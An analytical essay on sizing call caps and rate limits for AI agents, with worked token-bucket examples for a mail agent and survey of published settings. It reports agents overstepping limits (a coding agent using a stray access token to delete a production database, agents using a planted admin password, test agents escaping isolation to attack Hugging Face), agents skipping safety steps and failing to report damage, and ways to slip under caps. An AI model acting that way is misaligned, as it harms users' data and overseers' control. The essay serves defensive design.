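A cap can stop harmful bursts without stopping honest work only if the two differ in speed or length. The virus throttle rarely disturbed ordinary users because worms and normal network traffic differed in speed. Harmful and honest agent activity is harder to separate. According to Zuplo, an honest agent may make 10 to 50 calls within seconds and then pause for minutes, so a fixed limit either interrupts its work or leaves room for abuse. Zuplo gives no measurements, but the mail agent poses the same problem because it deletes the right messages and the wrong ones at the same speed, five a second.

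Harmful bursts may last longer than honest ones, even at the same speed. Deleting 300 newsletters takes a minute, while an agent in a loop continues until something stops it. The accounting agent that ran up a $50,000 bill made more than 15,000 calls. If its honest jobs never needed more than a few hundred calls, a session cap of 1,000 calls would have stopped the loop without affecting those jobs.

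### What a lower rate costs

Suppose an honest task needs K calls in quick succession and the bucket has capacity b and refill rate r. The first b calls go through at once and the others wait for new permits, so the task takes about (K − b)/r. If an agent goes wrong and someone stops it after time t, the bucket allows up to rt harmful calls on top of the initial b. Multiplying the two quantities gives

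(K − b)/r × rt = (K − b)t.

The refill rate cancels out, so if an operator halves the time the honest task takes by changing only the refill rate, the number of harmful calls beyond the initial burst doubles. The table shows this for a clean-up of 300 newsletters, with a bucket of 10 permits and an owner who responds after five minutes.

| Refill rate | Time to delete 300 newsletters | Most wrong deletions in five minutes |
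|---|---|---|
| 10 a minute | 29 min | 60 |
| 30 a minute | 9 min 40 s | 160 |
| 60 a minute | 4 min 50 s | 310 |

If the clean-up has to finish within five minutes, the bucket must allow 300 deletions in that time. The agent can then delete 300 wrong messages before the owner steps in. A faster response from the owner reduces the harm without slowing honest work.

### Setting a cap from logs

An operator can estimate the size of honest bursts from logs by finding the most calls each honest task made to the tool in any 60 seconds. If a task never makes more than N calls in any 60 seconds, a token bucket with a capacity of N and a refill rate of N per minute won't refuse any of its calls.

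The counts of honest tasks below are invented. They represent 200 tasks the mail agent carried out without a cap. The last column again assumes the owner responds after five minutes.

| Cap on deletions per minute | Honest tasks that would exceed it | Most wrong deletions in five minutes |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 80 (40%) | 30 |
| 10 | 30 (15%) | 60 |
| 30 | 8 (4%) | 180 |
| 60 | 4 (2%) | 360 |
| 300 | 0 | 1,500 |

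Raising the cap from 10 to 30 spares 22 tasks and adds 120 possible wrong deletions. Raising it again to 60 spares only four more and adds another 180. The cap of 300 has no effect because the runaway agent deletes exactly 300 messages a minute.

The logs also allow a prediction about the next task. If it is similar to the logged ones, its busiest minute is equally likely to fall anywhere in the ranking of all 201. To keep the chance of exceeding the cap at or below α, the operator sorts the n logged peaks from lowest to highest and sets the cap at number

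(n + 1)(1 − α), rounded up.

For 200 tasks and a 5% chance, the formula gives the 191st peak, which is at most 30 in the invented data. For a 1% chance, it gives the 199th, the second highest. With fewer than 99 logged tasks, the formula gives a position beyond the end of the list, so an operator can't use the logs to promise a 1% chance. Chen and colleagues use the same formula to correct their token budgets, though they warn that their full procedure doesn't give a strict guarantee. They calibrate the budgets separately for each model and type of business. An operator who switches the mail agent to a new model should likewise remeasure its bursts.

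Logs recorded under an existing cap are misleading because no task in them can exceed it. For example, *ToolBottleneckBench* (2026), a benchmark for agents under fixed limits, allows 1,024 tokens per model response and reports that 99% of responses in its successful runs used 476 or fewer. But a response cut off at the limit ends the run, so the successful runs exclude the cases where the limit did harm. The benchmark therefore includes a separate test of limits over a sixteenfold range.

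The share of tasks over the cap also doesn't show which tasks are affected. In the invented data, a cap of 30 affects only 4% of tasks, but these could include every large clean-up, which is the work the owner most needs an agent for.

Some benchmarks avoid this by setting a limit for each task. *ToolBottleneckBench* allows two more calls than the minimum needed to complete the task. *CodeActionBench* (2026), which tests agents that control robots, allows 14 calls for every minute an expert would need. These limits make tests comparable and aren't security measures. Most operators also don't know in advance how many calls a task needs. For a clean-up, though, the gateway could count the newsletters, ask the owner to confirm the number and allow that many deletions for this task only.

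### Reads and irreversible writes

The mail agent may have to read hundreds of messages to find the newsletters. A cap of 10 reads a minute would make it nearly useless and prevent little harm, since reading an ordinary message changes nothing. A low cap makes more sense for permanent deletion, because a mistaken deletion does lasting damage and a short wait is usually harmless.

The harm bound gives a cap for each tool. If H is the largest loss the operator will accept, h the harm per call and t the response time in minutes, a bucket with capacity N and a refill of N a minute must satisfy

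hN(1 + t) ≤ H.

If the owner accepts the loss of 60 messages and responds in five minutes, the cap on permanent deletions is 10 a minute. Moving a message to the trash does less harm, because the owner can restore it. If restoring a message is a twentieth as bad as losing it, the same total harm allows a cap of 200 a minute, and the clean-up of 300 newsletters finishes within a minute without any refusals. Offering the two actions as separate tools removes most of the conflict between stopping harmful bursts and allowing honest work, provided someone notices a mistake before the trash is emptied. Reading confidential records needs a lower cap than other reads, since each record may be part of a leak.

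According to *Rate Limiting Controls* from GitHub, a service for storing and developing software, agents in its workflow system have read-only credentials, and all their writes go through a channel with its own limits. By default, a workflow can assign work to only one further agent. If each agent could start three more, there would be 363 new agents after five rounds, compared with five under a limit of one. Choosing this limit requires no usage logs, because any higher limit permits exponential growth. A chain in which each agent starts one more could still continue indefinitely, so GitHub also stops the agent's part of a workflow after 20 minutes by default.

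### Published settings

The table gives the limits that several systems use and the reasons for them.

| Source | Setting | Purpose | Basis for the numbers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wang and colleagues | 10 calls to one tool in 5 seconds; 20 to one tool in 60 seconds; 60 in total in 60 seconds | raise the risk score when calls are unusually frequent | no data |
| Chinaei | 100 calls per tool per session | stop a runaway agent | no data |
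| GitHub | one assignment to an agent, one to a bot and one workflow start | prevent cascades and loops | an argument about growth, no usage data |
| GitHub | 10 seconds between agent assignments; 5 seconds between workflow starts | prevent bursts | no data |
| GitHub | 1–10 runs per user in a window, 60 minutes by default | stop users from starting workflows too often | the operator chooses |

None of these call limits comes with data on how often honest agents exceed it. By contrast, Chen and colleagues based their token budgets on records of honest runs. By default, GitHub's limit on users exempts anyone with permission to change the code, so it doesn't protect against mistakes by the people with the most access.

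In tests of ClawSentry, the gateway that Wang and colleagues built, agents completed 98.7% of tasks with no attack, compared with 100% without the gateway. That result is for the whole system, and none of the experiments switches off the frequency rule, so it doesn't show whether the rule's threshold of 10 calls in five seconds is sensible.

The mail agent would reach that threshold within two seconds of honest work. This may be acceptable, because ClawSentry responds by raising the risk score and possibly reviewing the calls more closely. Chinaei's limit is ten times higher but blocks further calls, so it would leave 200 of the 300 newsletters undeleted.

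*Agent Control Protocol* (2026), a specification for deciding which agent actions to permit, advises operators to base the threshold for repeated requests on the normal bursts of honest agents. A threshold of 1 suits critical infrastructure but would cause false alarms in busy automated systems, and the default of 3 is a compromise. The specification also recommends adjusting the settings using observed denial rates, but a low rate alone doesn't show that a setting is good, because a cap too high to stop anything also produces a low rate.

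### What to do at the limit

When an agent reaches its cap, the gateway can refuse the call, delay it, halt the agent or ask a person. The table compares these responses for the mail agent, whose bucket holds 10 permits and refills at 10 a minute.

| Response | Runaway agent, owner steps in after five minutes | Honest clean-up of 300 newsletters |
|---|---|---|
| Refuse the call | up to 60 wrong deletions | 29 minutes, if the agent keeps retrying |
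| Delay the call | up to 60 wrong deletions | 29 minutes, without refusals |
| Halt the agent | 10 wrong deletions | stops with 290 left |
| Ask a person | 10 wrong deletions, unless someone approves more | waits for an answer, then takes about a minute |

Refusing excess calls and delaying them allow the same number of deletions, but refusing them can cost more. A runaway agent that attempts five deletions a second would receive 1,440 refusals in five minutes, and its owner may pay for a model request after each one. The agent makes only about 60 attempts if the gateway delays the calls and the agent waits for each result. But a delayed call can exceed the time limit in the agent's own program, which then reports a failure even though the call may still run later. An agent that repeats a payment for this reason could pay twice. Delays are therefore safest for actions that do no harm if repeated.

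Halting an agent limits the damage best but leaves honest work unfinished, sometimes in a worse state than if it had never started. *Agent Control Protocol* suspends an agent after a certain number of denials. It recommends a suspension of less than 300 seconds for quick recovery from false alarms, and at least 600 seconds for an agent that may be under attack.

A gateway can reduce false alarms by halting only agents that make no progress. Chen and colleagues' gateway looks for identical calls, repeated errors and loops that change nothing by comparing recent calls, their results and the changes they made. This could catch the accounting agent, which kept trying to correct the same record, without stopping an honest agent that deletes a different newsletter each time. It wouldn't catch a mail agent that deletes the wrong messages, because each wrong deletion also changes the mailbox.

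Asking a person works only if the person reads the request. Suppose the cap interrupts 4% of honest tasks and one task in 10,000 runs away (the second figure is also invented). The owner would get about 400 requests from honest tasks for each one from a runaway task, and would probably be approving them out of habit by the time the runaway's request arrived. A useful request specifies which messages the agent would delete and how many, and the approval should cover only that number. If nobody is available, asking has the same effect as halting. Wang and colleagues' tests ran without a person, so the gateway blocked every call it would otherwise have held for a decision.

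### How agents react to a refusal

An honest agent ought to wait for a new permit and continue, but it can react in other ways. *Self-Healing Agentic Orchestrators for Reliable Tool-Augmented Large Language Model Systems* (2026) lists eight responses to a failure, including retrying, switching tools, making a new plan, asking for help and giving up. Its orchestrator limits the attempts, time and money spent on recovery so that one failure doesn't start a storm of retries. An agent that switches tools can also get around a cap on a single tool.

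The evidence on how much refusals hurt honest tasks is thin. Gupta (2026), in *ReliabilityBench*, tested agents on tasks such as scheduling and customer support while their tools failed in various ways. Rate limits hurt performance the most, but it was only 2.5% lower than with a mixture of faults. That comparison doesn't show how much rate limits reduce performance relative to tools that work normally.

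*Tool-Calling LLM Agents Under Realistic MCP Faults* (2026) found a much larger effect. When tools failed, the average task score fell from 8.08 to 3.23 out of 10, and a 120-billion-parameter model did no better than a 20-billion-parameter one. The results depended more on the software around the model than on its size, which suggests that operators should test how that software handles refusals. However, most of the faults were permanent, so they resemble a session cap that has run out more than a rate limit that lifts after six seconds.

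A refusal can also make an honest agent less careful. Ma, Li and colleagues (2026), in *The Detour Is the Danger*, gave agents tasks with a required safety step, such as backing up a file before changing it, and made some tools fail. When the failures targeted the safety step, agents dropped the protection afterwards in 41 of 249 runs. With random failures, they did so in 9 of 247, partly because fewer of those runs hit a fault. In 39 of these 50 runs, the agent still completed its task, so checking only the final result wouldn't have revealed the problem.

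DeepSeek V4 Pro dropped the protection in 7 of 36 runs when the safety step could fail once and in 20 of 36 when it could fail three times, but Qwen Plus showed no such pattern. Clear error messages didn't reliably help. Agents dropped the protection in 43 of 143 runs when told explicitly that the step had failed, and in 48 of 142 when told that the outcome was unknown.

These experiments tested failing safety tools, not call caps, and several of the models date from 2024 or 2025. But Ma and colleagues point out that an attacker could cause such a failure by using up a request allowance that the agent shares with other programs. An operator could also cause one by accident. If the mail agent is allowed 10 backups and 30 deletions a minute, it could delete 20 messages a minute without a backup. The delete function should therefore refuse to delete any message that has no backup.

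Ma and colleagues tested a gateway that enforces rules of this kind and observed no loss of protection in 576 scheduled runs. But blocking alone often left tasks unfinished, and advice on how to proceed safely helped some models. When the safety tool was failing, DeepSeek Flash safely completed 28 of 36 tasks if the gateway only blocked calls, and 35 of 35 if it also gave advice. GPT-4o mini's safe completions rose from 9 of 35 to 21 of 33, but that estimate is too uncertain to rule out no effect. For a call cap, the equivalent advice would be to wait six seconds and not to try another tool.

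Refusals also help attackers. Chinaei describes how an attacker can use a series of denials to map an agent's permissions. An attacker can learn the size of a call cap in the same way, since ten successful calls followed by a refusal suggest a limit of ten.

### A test of the cap alone

No published experiment appears to switch only the call cap on and off. *AgentWall* comes closest, but its 35 scripted calls test the counter, not its effect on an agent's work. Chinaei's experiment varies only how the monitor traces data. Wang and colleagues remove parts of ClawSentry other than the cap, and Chen and colleagues compare an agent that has their full set of controls with one that has none.

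A decisive test would run the same agents on the same tasks with the same content rules, without a cap and then with caps at several levels. It would need honest tasks with small and large bursts, and harmful runs at the same speeds. Some harmful runs would loop without making progress, and others would make changes that look like honest work. A person would stop the agent after the same amount of time in every harmful run.

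For each limit, the researchers would measure how many honest tasks the agents finished, how long those tasks took and how much harm the runaway agents did. They would also need to record whether agents switched tools or skipped safety steps after reaching the limit. Repeating the test with refusals, delays, halts and requests to a person would show how much the results depend on the response at the limit and how much on the number of calls allowed.

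Testing a cap requires many honest tasks, because a good cap interrupts few of them. If a cap interrupts none of n honest tasks, its true interruption rate could still be as high as about 3/n, at 95% confidence. Showing that it interrupts fewer than one in 100 would therefore take about 300 tasks with no interruptions.

Harmful loops should be the easy case, since some cap will probably stop them long before it affects honest work. No cap on calls can stop wrong deletions without affecting honest work if they happen at the same speed and in the same numbers as correct ones. For those deletions, it would be most useful to find out which response to an agent reaching the limit protects the most messages for a given delay to honest work.

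## Which harms remain when every call is under the limit?

The harm bound, h(b + rt), helps an operator only while h and t stay small, where h is the most harm one call can do and t is the time until someone stops the agent. If one call can destroy a database, or if nobody notices the agent for a month, the bound still holds but is high enough to allow a disaster. The bound also covers only one counter, and an organisation may have hundreds.

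The table lists the gaps, with examples from a mail agent whose bucket holds 10 permits and gains 10 a minute.

| Gap | Example | Remedy | Cost of the remedy |
|---|---|---|---|
| One call does all the damage | one command empties the mailbox | ask for approval, or delay the effect so that the owner can undo it | waiting, extra storage, approvals given out of habit |
| Harm builds up slowly | 14,410 deletions in a day | add hourly and daily limits | large honest jobs take longer or stop |
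| Use stays just below the limit | nine deletions a minute, none refused | alert the owner to sustained heavy use | false alarms |
| Many agents act at once | 100 agents delete 6,000 messages in five minutes | add a counter that all the agents share | honest agents compete for permits |
| One job uses several tools | deleting and archiving have separate counters | count similar actions together | someone has to classify every tool |
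| The order or content of the calls does the harm | the agent reads a confidential record, then sends an email | a rule about the sequence or the data | someone has to foresee the harm |

### When one call is enough

In April 2026, Cursor, a coding agent running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, deleted the production database of PocketOS, which makes software for car rental businesses. The founder, Jeremy Crane, said that a single call deleted the database and its backups in nine seconds, according to Tom's Hardware's *Claude-powered AI coding agent deletes entire company database in 9 seconds* (2026). Kaya, Bozoğlan and Gündoğdu report in *When an AI agent makes a mistake in a database* (2026) that the agent was working on a task in the staging environment, a copy of the system for testing, and its credentials didn't match. It found an access token in an unrelated file and used it to delete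 the storage volume that held the real database. The resulting outage lasted 30 hours, according to Computing's *AI coding agent goes rogue, deletes company database in nine seconds*.

The cloud provider, Railway, confirms the main facts. Abdelwahab explains in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that* that the token was valid for everything in the customer's account, so Railway's servers carried out the request immediately, with no way to undo it. A person who deleted the same volume through Railway's website would have had 48 hours to undo the deletion. Crane said that the call deleted the backups, but Abdelwahab writes that it made them look unavailable and that Railway also keeps disaster backups elsewhere. Railway recovered the data.

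No call cap above zero could have stopped this, because every such cap allows the first call. If h is the whole database, a bucket holding 10 permits lets the agent delete 10 databases at once. Nine seconds is also too short for anyone to step in.

Kaya and colleagues describe a similar case from February 2026 at the online data community DataTalks.Club. An agent ran one command that deleted the production database and its automatic snapshots. Amazon's support staff restored the data a day later from an internal snapshot. In both cases the agent could reach the customer's own backups, and the data survived because the provider had another copy.

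Making the call reversible lowers h. Railway announced in *Undoable volume deletes* (2026) that it now waits 48 hours before carrying out a deletion requested by a program, so the customer loses the data only if nobody notices in that time. The drawback is that someone has to store data the customer meant to delete. Abdelwahab claims that the problem can't happen again, but the delay applies only to deleting whole volumes. An agent with a database login could still delete or overwrite rows.

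Kaya and colleagues tested two other remedies, backups and restricted accounts. They wrote scripts for 22 typical mistakes, such as dropping a table or deleting every row, and ran them on four database systems. They recovered every protected row using the minimum backups that the vendors recommend. This is good evidence that the recommended backups work, at least when they are restored within about ten minutes of the mistake, the longest delay tested.

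Restricted accounts did less well. In a second experiment, small language models worked on tasks with hidden hazards, using accounts that in most systems couldn't drop or empty a table but could still delete rows. Losses were lower on six of the eight database systems, though the evidence was clear for only two. On four of the systems, the accounts mainly protected a spare copy of one table and hardly changed how many original rows were lost. In 24 of 4,032 trials, the agent used an administrator's password that the researchers had planted in the database, mostly after the restricted account had blocked it. Larger models might behave differently.

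Some calls can't be undone. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026), an analysis of 207 incidents and exploits, gives the example of a leaked password, which can't be made secret again once someone has read it. The operator can set the gateway to require a person's approval for these calls. But the same analysis concludes that users can't reliably recognise what a tool call will do to their files. They also can't count on the agent to tell them afterwards. In 68% of the reports that recorded the agent's reaction, it carried on as if nothing had gone wrong.

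Approval works best when the request shows the call's effect as well as its text. *Holding Agents Accountable with Verifiable Agent Insurance* (2026) considers what an approval rule could have caught in nine reported incidents, including the deletion of Summer Yue's emails. If her agent deleted them through a terminal, the rule could flag the terminal command but not the emails. In another of the nine, an agent running GPT-5.6 Sol got the location of the user's home folder wrong and deleted the folder with one command. A user asked to approve that command would have had to work out which folder it would delete.

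### Slow harm and longer windows

Over 24 hours, the mail agent's bucket allows 10 + 10 × 1,440 = 14,410 deletions. The operator chose the cap assuming that the owner would step in after five minutes. If the owner is asleep or on holiday, the cap gives little protection.

Detection can take much longer than a day. TechTarget's *When AI agents go rogue* (2026) describes three cases that Anthropic disclosed in July 2026, in which its Claude models gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems. One went undetected for months. If the mail agent went undetected for 90 days, it could delete about 1.3 million messages without exceeding its cap.

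The usual remedy is to keep the short-window limit for bursts and add limits over longer windows to restrain the total number of calls. The table shows the effect of adding one-hour and one-day sliding windows to the mail agent's bucket. The last column shows how long a legitimate clean-up of 300 newsletters would take.

| Limits on deletions | Most in five minutes | Most in an hour | Most in a day | Time for 300 newsletters |
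|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bucket only | 60 | 610 | 14,410 | 29 min |
| Bucket, 200 an hour | 60 | 200 | 4,800 | 1 h 9 min |
| Bucket, 200 an hour, 400 a day | 60 | 200 | 400 | 1 h 9 min |

The clean-up takes longer because the agent deletes 200 newsletters in the first 19 minutes and then has to wait until the hour is over. The daily limit doesn't delay the clean-up, but it leaves only 100 deletions for the rest of the day. If the owner wants another large clean-up that afternoon, someone has to raise the limit. The gateway also has to store the daily count somewhere that survives a restart, or each restart will give the agent a new allowance.

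A daily limit is much better than the bucket alone, but 400 deletions a day still adds up to 12,000 in a month. Only a session cap keeps the total from growing.

*Persistent Billable State* (2026), which studies attacks that run up an agent's bill, combines three caps that don't depend on time. They limit the calls the model may request in one turn, the number of consecutive turns in which it may use tools, and the total number of calls. The strictest setting allows 2 calls a turn, 3 consecutive tool turns and 10 calls in all, and the loosest allows 5, 10 and 30. An agent that makes many calls at once reaches the per-turn cap, while one that makes a long chain of single calls reaches the cap on consecutive turns. But even the loosest setting would leave at least 270 of the 300 newsletters in the mailbox.

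### Staying just below the limit

A mail agent that deletes nine messages a minute never runs out of permits. It can delete 12,960 messages a day without the gateway refusing a call, so an alarm that counts refusals won't go off. The agent needn't be staying under the limit deliberately. A slow mail server could hold it to that speed, or it might slow down after its first refusal.

*The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* recommends an alert when an agent approaches its token budget. An alert for a rate limit should respond to sustained heavy use, because one busy minute means little. Suppose the gateway alerts the owner when the agent deletes more than 240 messages in any 30 minutes, which is 80% of what the refill rate allows. An agent that deletes nine a minute would set off the alert after about 27 minutes, but one that deletes eight a minute would stay at exactly 240 and could delete 11,520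 messages a day without ever setting it off.

Like a cap, an alert therefore misses harmful calls made at a rate below its threshold. But an alert doesn't interrupt the agent, so the operator can set the threshold lower than would be practical for a cap.

If the operator sets the alert threshold too low, the owner will learn to ignore the alert. The honest clean-up runs at the full permitted speed and would trigger it about 23 minutes into every run. Some software keeps agents close to a limit on purpose. *HiveMind* (2026), a scheduler for groups of agents, pauses them by default when about 10% of a model provider's limit remains, to avoid refusals. Steady use just below a limit can therefore be a sign of good scheduling.

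The alert is more useful if the gateway has some information about the task. If the owner has just confirmed a clean-up of 300 newsletters, 300 deletions are expected, but the same number at three in the morning, with no clean-up in progress, justifies a message to the owner.

### Many agents at once

When each agent has its own bucket, the total allowance grows with the number of agents. One hundred mail agents can together delete 6,000 messages in five minutes, 1,000 of them immediately, and 1,441,000 in a day. Each agent stays within its cap, so a gateway that counts calls only per agent would not refuse any of them.

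An incident in July 2026 shows roughly how many agents can act together. During tests of their hacking abilities, agents run by OpenAI broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. OpenAI had meant the agents to work in isolation. METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI models, estimates in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) that roughly 1,200 of them communicated with each other and about 700 joined the attack. OpenAI's technical report dates the compromise to 11–13 July and the company's detection of suspicious internal activity to 19 July. The agent counts don't show what a call cap would have done. But 700 mail agents with separate caps could delete 42,000 messages in five minutes if each stayed within its cap and deleted 60.

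The remedy is a bucket that all the agents share. Suppose it holds 50 permits and refills at 50 a minute, and each deletion takes a permit from both the agent's own bucket and the shared one. The 100 agents can then delete at most 300 messages in five minutes, instead of 6,000. The separate buckets are still necessary because, after an initial burst, they limit a single runaway agent to 10 of the 50 permits added to the shared bucket each minute.

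The common bucket makes honest agents wait for each other. If ten of them each start cleaning up 300 newsletters at the same time, they take 59 minutes instead of 29. *The Hitchhiker's Guide* recommends a shared limit on model tokens for all agents that use the same key, and a queue that lets urgent requests go ahead of routine ones. A similar queue for tool calls would make the wait less annoying for users, but it wouldn't raise the total number of calls allowed.

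A shared counter can also fail because of a common programming mistake. Suppose one permit is left and two agents ask for it at nearly the same moment. The program reads the count to handle the first agent's request and finds one permit. Before subtracting it, the program reads the count again for the second agent's request and finds the same permit, so both calls go through. A lock prevents this by making the program finish reading and updating the count for one request before it starts the next.

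In *Token Budgets*, Khan (2026) tested this mistake with a spending budget shared by several agents. The agents overspent in all 30 runs without a lock and in none with a properly locked counter. Khan also collected 63 confirmed cases of agents exceeding their budgets, from public reports about 21 software frameworks, and found the same pattern in 11 entries of his wider catalogue. The experiment concerned money, but a call cap needs the same bookkeeping. A test with one agent can't reveal the fault, so operators should test a shared counter with many simultaneous calls.

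The operator must also decide which agents share a limit. *Agent libOS* (2026), a design that manages agents much as an operating system manages programs, counts each operation against the limits of the agent that performs it, the agent that started that one, and so on up the chain, so an agent can't escape its limit by creating helpers. But 100 agents that 100 employees have started separately don't share a limit unless the operator places them under a common parent.

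It is safer to attach the counter to whatever the agents could damage. If the gateway counts all deletions in one shared mailbox, the limit applies no matter how many agents there are or who started them. For harm spread across many mailboxes, the organisation also needs a counter for all of them combined, with a limit high enough for a normal working day.

### One job, several tools

An agent with several tools can spread its calls over several counters. The mail agent might be able to remove a message from the inbox by deleting it, archiving it, marking it as spam or moving it to another folder. If each of these tools has its own bucket of 10 permits with a refill of 10 a minute, the agent can remove 240 messages from the inbox in five minutes.

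The gateway can instead use one counter for all actions with similar effects. Archiving a message could use a fraction of a permit, since it is easier to reverse than deletion. The groups are hard to define. If a group is too broad, an agent that archives a few hundred old messages may have no permits left for a deletion the owner needs. A new tool should count toward the strictest group until someone classifies it.

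Lower-level counters avoid some of this work. *Agent libOS* also counts the bytes that an agent reads from and writes to files, whichever tool it uses. Overwriting a large file uses a lot of the byte budget, whether the agent uses an editor or a script. But deleting the same file may write almost nothing, so a byte budget can miss the more harmful action.

### What no counter can catch

A shared counter can extend a cap across agents and tools, and a longer window can extend it over more time, but neither can distinguish harmful work from legitimate work that makes the same number of calls.

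The PocketOS deletion took one call, which is never an unusual number. An agent that reads a confidential record and then emails someone outside the company makes only two calls. *STAC* (Li, He and colleagues, 2025) tested eight agents and found that calls that look harmless on their own can combine into harm. Mistakes can also be as frequent as correct work. An agent that answers 100 customers a day and promises each of them the wrong refund makes as many calls as one that answers them correctly.

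A counter can still limit how often such harm happens. If the support agent can send at most 100 emails a day, at most 100 customers a day receive a wrong promise. That limit may be useful, but the operator needs some other check to find out that the promises are wrong.

### How common is each gap?

Public incident records can't yet show which harms remain when every call is under the limit. *The Agent Incident Registry* (Kumar, HN and colleagues, 2026), probably the most detailed collection, contains 487 records of events from 2022 to 2026 in which AI agents caused harm, came under attack or proved vulnerable in tests. In 92 records the system failed without any attacker, and 87 of those failures did real harm. To sort these failures by gap, a researcher would need to know what tools the agent had, how many calls it made and whether anyone could reverse the damage. The agent's access to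 tools is unknown in all 487 records, and too few sources report on reversibility to allow analysis. In 390 records, the sources don't mention how any safety control performed.

The collection also includes only failures that someone made public, not the tasks that went well or the failures that nobody reported. Kumar and colleagues warn against using their numbers as failure rates, partly because people seldom report a control that worked. Khan gives a similar warning about his 63 cases, which he chose because a budget had been exceeded. Those cases show that the problem recurs in software by many different developers, but they can't be used to estimate how often it occurs.

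The records are also incomplete. *When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf* (2026) compared incidents with "agent" in the title from two public databases of AI incidents. One database had 20 and the other had 16, but only six appeared in both. If each database were an independent random sample, that overlap would imply about 53 incidents in total, of which the two databases hold 30. The true number could be much higher, because both databases depend on published reports and tend to miss the same unpublished cases.

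Operators can get better evidence from their own gateways. For every task, harmful or not, a log could record the time of each call, the agent, the tool, what the call changed and whether anyone could undo the change. For harmful tasks, it should also record when someone stopped the agent. *LLM-enabled Applications Require System-Level Threat Monitoring* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) argues for routine monitoring of this kind and lists storms of tool calls and gaps in rate limits among the things to watch for. It is a position paper and doesn't measure how often either occurs.

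An operator could use such a log to work out how much of the harm came from the single most damaging call in each task. If nearly all of it did, approval and undo would deserve more effort than any cap. The operator could also replay the log with a daily limit or a shared counter added, and count the harmful and legitimate calls that each would have blocked. To judge near-limit alerts, the operator could count how many legitimate tasks would trigger one for every harmful task caught.

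One operator's log will often be too small to show how frequently the worst cases occur. If one task in 100,000 ends in a single catastrophic call, a company that runs 10,000 tasks a year would expect to see one such case in ten years. Companies would have to pool their logs, including the uneventful ones, to estimate a rate that low.
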